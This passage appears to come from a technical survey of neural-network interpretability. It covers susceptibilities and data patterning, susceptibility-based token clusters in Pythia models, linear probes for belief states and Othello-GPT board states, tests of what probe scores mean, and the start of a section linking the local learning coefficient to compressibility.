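Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, illustrate this with a simulated magnet, a 20 × 20 grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They removed spins to form a wall between two regions on the right, both of which stayed open to a third region on the left. They then chose two spins in each region and calculated how strongly the total spin of each region varied with each chosen spin. The values were 25–41 within a spin's own region, about 11–16 between a right-hand spin and the left region, and at most about 1 across the wall. Someone who saw only these 18 numbers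 could work out that there were three regions and that a barrier separated two of them.

However, whether the responses reveal structure depends on the temperature. In a similar simulation with a small gap in the wall, a spin's own side responded more than 25 times as strongly as the other side at a moderate temperature. Near the critical temperature, where spins influence one another over long distances, the ratio fell towards 1, so the responses no longer revealed the wall. In a neural network, the setting nβ, which researchers have to choose, acts as an inverse temperature.

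### Minus a covariance

For a network, weight settings take the place of arrangements of spins, and a change in the data takes the place of the magnetic field. To study one head, researchers draw settings of its weights with SGLD, as for the refined LLC. For each draw w, let φ(w) be the rise in the average loss above its value at the trained weights. If a share h of the data is replaced by new text, the posterior shifts, and so does the average of φ. The susceptibility χ is the initial rate of this change, divided by nβ:

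χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of average φ with h) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL(w) is the loss on the new text minus the loss on ordinary text. The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. The second equality, a standard result in statistical physics, means that samples drawn with the original data are enough, so researchers do not have to retrain the network or sample again on the new data.

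The "new text" can be a single token in its context. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss. Suppose three draws of a head's weights give these values for two tokens, A and B:

| Draw | φ | ΔL for token A | ΔL for token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

For token A, the deviations of φ are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and those of ΔL are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Their products are 0.03, 0 and 0.03, which average 0.02, so χ is −0.02. For token B, χ is +0.02.

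Reweighting the draws gives the same answer. If token A replaces 1% of the data and nβ is 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, each draw's posterior probability changes by a factor of exp(−0.3 × ΔL). Draw 3 loses the most probability, and the average of φ falls from 0.200 to 0.194. Dividing this change of −0.006 by nβ × h, which is 0.3, gives −0.02.

A negative value suggests that the head supports the prediction. The draws that damage the head most, as measured by the overall loss, also make token A least likely. Token B becomes more likely as the damage grows, which suggests that the head normally makes it less likely. Baker and colleagues call these two relations expression and suppression.

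"Works against" can be too strong, because ΔL compares the token with the average. Suppose damage to a head raises the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on a third token by only 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The head helps to predict this token, but χ is positive because the head helps less here than it does on average. Baker and colleagues read the signs of standardised values, from which they have subtracted each head's mean over all tokens, but these values still compare a token with the average one. In the same model, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, found that all the heads' raw susceptibilities to repeated sequences were positive, including those of the induction heads, which would mean that induction heads work against induction if the sign were taken literally.

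### The response matrix of a small transformer

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer model whose heads earlier studies had classified. Their probe datasets came mostly from the Pile, a public collection of text, and included computer code, court opinions, patents, mathematics problems and company emails. Each probe replaced 10% of the ordinary data with text from one dataset. The results form a response matrix, with one row per dataset and one column per head.

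For a finer analysis, they gave each token its own row, using 20,000 tokens from each dataset. They standardised the columns and applied principal component analysis to each layer's eight heads. This technique finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. These patterns are called principal components, or PCs, and are different from the components of the network.

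| | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Heads | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All alike | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly the bracket-matching heads | Closing brackets against other tokens |

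Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as word segmentation, the task of finding where words begin and end. PC1 explains 99.14% of the variance in the second layer and 95.34% in the first, so the heads respond to most tokens in almost the same way. With eight standardised columns and a uniform PC1, these shares correspond to average correlations between heads of about 0.99 and 0.95. All the differences between heads are in the remaining 0.9% of the variance in the second layer and 4.7% in the first.

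The method used to estimate susceptibilities may account for some of this uniformity. The formula takes the mean of ΔL from a separate set of draws in which all the network's weights vary, not just those of one head. That mean differs from token to token but is the same for every head, so it adds a shared pattern to all the columns. PC1 could therefore partly measure how easily a token's prediction breaks when the whole network is disturbed.

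PC2 explains much less of the variance than PC1 but is more informative. It is positive on the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head, and negative on all the others, including the second layer's multigram heads. The induction circuit stood out in the same way in four models trained from different random starts, which is the best reason to think PC2 is more than noise.

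Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit supports repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them. The signs alone are weak evidence for the suppression. Principal components are perpendicular to one another, so if PC1 is uniform across heads, every later component must be positive on some heads and negative on others. The method was therefore bound to find two opposing groups in each layer, so the evidence is which heads ended up in which group.

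PC3 is positive on five heads, three of which were known to match brackets. Baker and colleagues describe this relation as looser than the one between PC2 and induction. They could recognise both groups because earlier ablations had established what the heads do. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablation on individual tokens, so the two methods measure different things even where their results for the heads agree.

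### Following susceptibilities through training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurements at checkpoints of the same model. They analysed both layers together and found that PC1's share of the variance fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training. The heads had become more specialised, although most of their response was still shared.

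The induction circuit appeared at roughly the time when induction heads form, judging by their attention patterns. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among repeated-sequence tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. But the susceptibilities to these tokens had been growing slowly since about step 2,000, and their growth sped up shortly before step 10,000.

Wang, Baker and colleagues also mapped the tokens with UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. By the end of training, the tokens formed a long body, with different types, such as numbers and word endings, in different stretches. A flat "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks, which nobody had noticed before, stuck out from the body. The tokens in the fin all followed other spaces, and those with more spaces before them tended to lie further out. This suggests that the model keeps some count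 of consecutive spaces, but the researchers have not found the mechanism.

UMAP can distort distances, so a shape on the map may not reflect a real structure. The researchers relied on large features that did not depend on fine details of the map, and the maps of three further training runs looked similar. Wang and Murfet later tested the fin by changing the training text. When they collapsed runs of spaces into single spaces and trained a new model, its map of the original text no longer had a coherent fin. In another experiment, they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. This result is harder to interpret because they drew the map from the altered text, which contains far more long runs of brackets. Retraining, the change in the mapped text, or both could have produced the new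 fin.

### Spectroscopy: 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Chemists can identify the structure of a molecule from the frequencies of light it absorbs. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used tokens in place of frequencies. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, they computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile.

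Their theory explains why the tokens should form clusters. The true probabilities of every possible next token in every context form a table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. A standard decomposition splits this table into patterns called modes. Each susceptibility is a sum of contributions from the modes, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. The reverse does not hold, because two tokens may also have similar susceptibilities when the network has not learned the difference between them. Computing the modes of real text would require the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the link between a particular cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

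To find the clusters, Gordon and colleagues first subtracted each token's average over all heads, which removes the uniform pattern that dominated the smaller model. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If 200 of the 1,000 link ends in a group belong to links that leave it, its conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance of about 1. After examining each group, the algorithm removes it from the data and looks for another.

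This produced 510 clusters, each containing from a few dozen to several thousand tokens. Some separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting are in different clusters, as are the brackets in "f(x)" and in a list item such as "(a)". Others group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the names of variables after a multiplication sign. Several clusters correspond to successive parts of an HTML tag.

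Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. They examined 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely and found that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens well. The label "interpretable" is therefore based on a brief review of 510 clusters and a careful review of 30. Interpretable clusters also vary widely in how interesting they are, since even a cluster made up entirely of one punctuation mark qualifies because it is easy to describe.

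Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list. The comparison is independent because sparse autoencoders use activations, whereas susceptibilities come from disturbing the weights. The researchers counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and only weakly active on tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

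The features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model trained on the same text, because none were available for Pythia-14M. A match therefore shows that two quite different methods identify similar groups of tokens. It could reflect a regularity in the text that both models learned, perhaps by different mechanisms, and it does not show that either model uses the feature. An unmatched cluster is not necessarily a failure, because several features are usually active on a token, while the clustering assigns each token to at most one group. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the percentage.

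They also checked whether the clusters persist in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. They kept the token groups from Pythia-14M but recomputed the links from each larger model's susceptibilities. The conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, so tokens within a group were still much closer to one another than random tokens would be.

This is evidence that larger models still respond to the patterns found in the small one. The results are less encouraging for discovering new patterns in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters, although larger models presumably recognise more patterns. They suggest that sampling becomes harder, that distances become noisier with more heads, and that responses to more patterns blur the groups together. The method is also expensive, because every head needs its own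 set of draws. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 on one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 410 million weights and $5,000 on one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion.

### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

A susceptibility describes how a posterior around fixed weights would respond to new data. A network that trains on the new data may respond differently. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, objects that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong measured reproducibility directly for a different intervention, training small modular-addition networks for 200 steps with three times the usual weight decay. The effect on test loss after 500 steps was similar each time training continued from the same checkpoint.

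Wang and Murfet came closer to a test of susceptibilities by retraining networks on data chosen with their help. If μ is the list of average φ values for the heads and dh is a small change in the data, then, apart from the constant nβ, the response matrix χ predicts

dμ = χ dh

Patterning runs this equation backwards. Researchers choose the change in structure they want and solve for the change in the data:

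dh = χ⁺ dμ

Suppose adding one unit of text A raises the φ values of two heads by 2 and 1, while adding one unit of text B raises both by 1. Adding a unit of A and removing a unit of B would then raise the first value by 1 and leave the second unchanged. In practice there are far more tokens than heads, so many changes in the data would have the same predicted effect, and the pseudoinverse χ⁺ gives the smallest one.

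Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. PC2 pairs this circuit with repeated sequences, so under the equation, changing the circuit requires reweighting tokens according to their PC2 values. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models trained with a factor of 1, the ordinary weighting, usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a factor of 4 often had three.

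Someone who already knew what induction heads do could have picked out repeated sequences without susceptibilities, so this experiment mainly confirms that the measurements lead to the right tokens. The intervention was also not perfectly selective, since a factor of 0 somewhat changed responses to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets.

The result of their other experiment is harder to predict from common sense. The task, which Li and colleagues designed in 2025, is to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore answer every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. A network that checks nesting rejects the omitted sequences and scores near 1 on them, while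 one that only counts accepts them and scores near 0.

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so in theory the posterior should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's. They identified two types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and in the running count, closing brackets are ahead for more of the sequence than opening brackets are. Both rules reject both types, so adding examples of either type does not show the network which rule is right. They generated more examples of each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

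| Training data | Mean score on the omitted sequences | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – | – |
| More "almost nested" | 0.004 | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting |
| More "almost equal" | 0.497 | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting |

With extra "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences were meant to favour nesting by making the counting solution more complex. They did move more networks towards nesting, but they made the nesting solution simpler instead. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in favour of nesting, so the result agrees with the theory about which solution the posterior prefers. However, the prediction about how the new data would change each LLC failed. Wang and Murfet suggest that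 their change in the data was too large for a first-order approximation, which is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

This experiment also tests the equation less strictly than the induction experiment does. The researchers looked at the examples with the largest differences in susceptibility, recognised two types and wrote rules to generate more, so human judgement came between the measurements and the new data. They also had networks that had already learned each rule, whereas someone trying to produce a structure that no existing network has could not measure its susceptibilities.

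Unlike most of the evidence for singular learning theory, these results come from experiments in which the researchers intervened on the data and observed what formed. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning assumes gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours, and they count their results as evidence for that assumption. They made every change before training began. Adjusting the data while a structure is forming, as proposed in 2023, is still future work. Later papers apply susceptibilities outside language (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, 2026) and patterning to a reward model with nine billion weights (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, *Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

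## Linear probes that recover belief states and game boards

Gordon and colleagues could not compare their 510 clusters with the true structure of text, because nobody knows it. Two lines of research avoid this problem by training transformers on data with a known hidden state. One uses data generated by a small random process, and the other uses lists of moves in the board game Othello, where the hidden state is the board position. Researchers can calculate the hidden state for every input and check whether a probe recovers it from the network's activations.

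### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

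Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the observer starts with even odds. The next symbol has probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After seeing it, the observer's probability for A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The process may then change state. If it switches with probability 0.2, the probability that it is now in A drops to 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.69. Seeing the same symbol again raises that probability to 0.91.

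A single formula covers both steps for any number of states. Let η be the belief, written as a row of numbers, and let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol also computes these beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 for each. It then emits the symbol matching its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability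 0.075.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 give a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. An observer who starts at the centre and sees the first state's symbol, then the second's, ends with beliefs of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Seeing the symbols in the opposite order swaps the first two numbers. Each symbol maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Repeating these three maps produces copies within copies, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

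The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a context of ten symbols. Shai and colleagues recorded the final residual stream for every possible input and fitted one linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. The fit improved gradually during training, along with the network's predictions.

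Overfitting does not explain the result. The linear map has 195 parameters, while there are 88,572 possible contexts of up to ten symbols. When the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data, its error on the other 80% was about the same. They also shuffled the beliefs, so that each activation was paired with the belief for another input. The target points still formed the fractal, but the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

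In Mess3, the belief and the probabilities of the next symbol determine each other, so any network that predicts the next symbol well must contain enough information to recover the belief. A probe's success might therefore reflect only next-symbol prediction. To test this, the researchers used a second process, which emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match, and repeats. After the first bit of a group, the next bit is random whatever the first bit was, but an observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. Many of the 36 possible belief states likewise give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones.

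The network kept these distinctions. Distances between the beliefs decoded from it matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the linear map recovered the full set of beliefs only when it received the activations of all the layers together, so a probe on the final layer alone would have missed it.

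Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. They did not test whether their own networks use the beliefs they found. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) partly explained the mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An attention head reads all the earlier symbols in parallel and cannot revise a belief one symbol at a time. They adjusted the equations for ideal prediction to account for this, and the adjusted equations predicted the heads' attention patterns and the vectors the heads write.

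### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed, and the list of moves doesn't include these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the previous ones. Each token named a square, and the network received no information about the rules, the board or the colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this result, because the error rate was still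 only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

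*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. If one direction in the activations means "mine", the representation of a black disc points along it on Black's turns and against it on White's. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights every turn, which it cannot do, but a nonlinear probe can adjust for whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for the old labels.

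Both groups also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

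### What a probe's score can mean

A probe can score well on held-out data for several reasons other than the one a researcher hopes for. This now matters in practice as well as in research, because companies use probes in deployed products. Each test below addresses a different alternative explanation.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels | The variable may be easy to read from the input |
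| Untrained network | The architecture passes on the information without any training | Training may have produced a different, correlated variable |
| Prediction from simple features of the input | An easier variable accounts for the score | The network may not use the variable |
| Removing the probed information | The output does not depend on the probed directions | Other variables may share those directions |
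| Changing the probed information | The variable has no influence on the output | The network may also have other ways to get the answer |

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, in which each word gets a random but fixed label, such as an arbitrary part of speech. A probe can succeed on a control task only by learning the labels itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy, which is one reason researchers prefer them.

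A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, on average by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

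Untrained networks are a useful baseline for probes because even random weights preserve much of the input. Nonlinear probes were right on about 75% of squares in an untrained Othello-GPT and 98% in the trained one, so training accounts for the difference. The linear probes for black and white improved only from 73% to 80%. The same comparison matters for the bracket experiments on Pythia-1B, because a probe for nesting depth already succeeds at initialisation.

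Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison: how well simple features of the input predict the variable. For Othello, Garg used who placed each disc and when, without working out which discs changed colour. This "floor" was right on 80% of squares, while the linear probe for black and white was right on 74%, so that probe's score is no evidence that the network keeps track of colour changes. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the floor.

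The results for language models are mixed. Llama-2's activations predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² well above the 0.61 that Garg obtained from the spelling of their names. Within New York City, spelling alone gave an R² of 0.33, while the published probes of two model sizes gave 0.22 and 0.36. As a similar check, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats published analyses with static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context.

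Garg also compares each score with a ceiling, the best possible score given the full input. In small transformers that had to infer a hidden variable from noisy studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the network was still recovering about the same share of the available information, and the lower R² was not evidence that the representation had deteriorated.

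None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the variable. Removing the probed information tests this, but a drop in performance is ambiguous on its own, as the earlier bracket experiments showed. The Othello interventions are more convincing because they produced a specific result that was predicted in advance. Random disruption would probably make the network's moves worse, but there is no reason it would produce the legal moves of one particular altered board.

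### Richer processes and pretrained language models

Describing a belief takes many more numbers when several hidden processes run at once. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over all of them takes 242 numbers. If the processes are independent, a network can keep a separate belief about each one, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five such processes into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token indicated that it had five parts.

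Their transformers learned the compact form. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a representation of the joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

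This may help to explain Othello-GPT. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that in a game with full information the belief state is the board, but that a residual stream could not fit a separate dimension for every possible board. The moves determine the board exactly, so storing each square separately loses no information. The three possibilities for each square take two dimensions, so 64 squares need only 128 dimensions, and Othello-GPT has 512.

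Probing for belief states is harder in real text because nobody can calculate the correct belief. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable to ordinary text. While a language model was generating text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the process kept the current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the resulting text.

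A linear map from this transformer's activations to the ideal beliefs reached an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the process. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the fit therefore requires only recognising each direction's effect on the text, and knowledge of the ring accounts for at most the remaining 0.08. A separate measurement gave clearer evidence that the model had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and tested how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, but it did not stand out in the control models.

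*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained model, without planting any beforehand. Beliefs over three states should fill a triangle, so Levinson looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features whose combined activity formed a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. The search found 13 candidate groups. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

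Steering the model's output gave some further support to only one of the five, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the best random group's 0.36. It passed the prediction test near the corners of its triangle, where a belief would be almost certain, but failed in the interior, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

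The evidence is better when the prompt defines what the model should infer. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted Llama-3.2 with samples from a normal distribution and found that its beliefs about the distribution's parameters lie on curved surfaces in its activations. Adding a fixed direction, as in the Othello interventions, moved the activations off the surface and changed other properties of the belief. Interventions that followed the surface avoided this. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that models' internal representations move smoothly along a curve as a prompt supplies more evidence, and that their position on the curve correlates strongly with an ideal Bayesian's uncertainty.

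### The dispute over coherent world states

Many researchers describe Othello-GPT as having a world model. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses of the term. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if a probe can decode the state of the world from its activations. The strong sense also requires the representation to be coherent, influence the output and support generalisation to new situations. The Othello interventions provide good evidence that the representation influences the output, but not that it is coherent or supports generalisation.

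In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that language models trained on Othello learn a world model of the game. They trained seven kinds of language model and matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. The features were also similar across models. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work provided. However, it mainly concerns the layout of the board, which a network could learn without tracking every disc.

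Nanda and colleagues found that the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This may be because most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler rules could be enough. Changing the board representation still changed the moves in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network therefore seems to combine the board with other methods. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) also concludes that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour, and cites Othello-GPT's use of brittle heuristics.

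*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game to show that legal moves are also weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. A model should accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. If the sequences lead to different states and a continuation is legal from only one of them, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

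They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always chose a valid turn, and a successful probe for the taxi's location made their activations appear to encode it. But their continuations were inconsistent, and the street map reconstructed from them contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours, a failure that the probe's success did not predict.

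*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that an Othello model trained on random games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games did not. It concludes that models learn only as much of the world's structure as they need to fit their training data. Random games reach a much wider range of positions, but Li and colleagues' collections also had over a hundred times as many random games as championship games, so the amount of data could also explain the difference.

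A later test gave worse results for Othello. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on small datasets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises from the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had not improved either score. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves.

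The probes could still be right despite this result. The error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth and last, and Shai and colleagues' second process showed that a final layer can lose distinctions that aren't needed for the next prediction. Fine-tuning may build mostly on what reaches the end of the network, even if earlier layers contain the full board. If so, being able to decode the board is of little help in predicting how the network will generalise when it learns something new.

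Large language models may not maintain a complete state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes did not find the contents of all the boxes at the final token, and the model seemed to gather the contents of a particular box only after a question about that box appeared in the text. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) accurately recovers the changing state of a story from a language model with fixed weights, but its decoder contains explicit rules for how the state changes. The two findings are compatible if the language model supplies information about individual events and the decoder combines it into a single state.

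## Measuring models of up to nine billion parameters

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large language model, so researchers can't check an estimate against it the way they can check a probe for an Othello board against the real board. Compression offers an indirect check. If a low LLC means that the data leave the weights a lot of freedom, then a model with a low LLC should perform almost as well when its weights are stored less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

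### Description length

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by how short a message it allows. Suppose a sender and a receiver have agreed on a network architecture. The sender first transmits values for the weights, then the data, encoded using that network's predictions. Better predictions shorten the second part of the message, but specifying the weights more precisely lengthens the first.

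If an error of ε in the loss is acceptable, the sender only has to name a region of weight space, not an exact point. Naming a region that fills a share V of the space costs log(1/V), and V shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so the cost is about λ log(1/ε). With n examples, the error adds about nε to the second part, so making ε much smaller than 1/n saves almost nothing. Setting ε to 1/n gives a cost of

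λ log n

This term also appears in the free energy formula. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose total length exceeds the ideal by this amount, apart from a log log n term and a constant. The ideal is the length for someone who already knows the true distribution of the data.

Practical compression does not use this code. Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid, and the paper connects it to the LLC by a looser argument. If neighbouring grid points are a distance h apart, each point stands for a cell of volume h^d. Requiring this volume to be no larger than the volume of acceptable settings gives the number of bits per weight:

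bits ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, the bits needed should therefore grow linearly with the LLC. But the argument compares only volumes, and a cell with a small enough volume may still not fit inside the acceptable region. For example, if the loss is (u + v)² and the tolerance is 0.0001, the acceptable strip is about 0.01 wide and 1 long, roughly the same area as a square with sides of 0.1. Rounding both weights to a grid with that spacing can raise the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether quantization follows the LLC.

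### Compressing Pythia

The Pythia models all learned from the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

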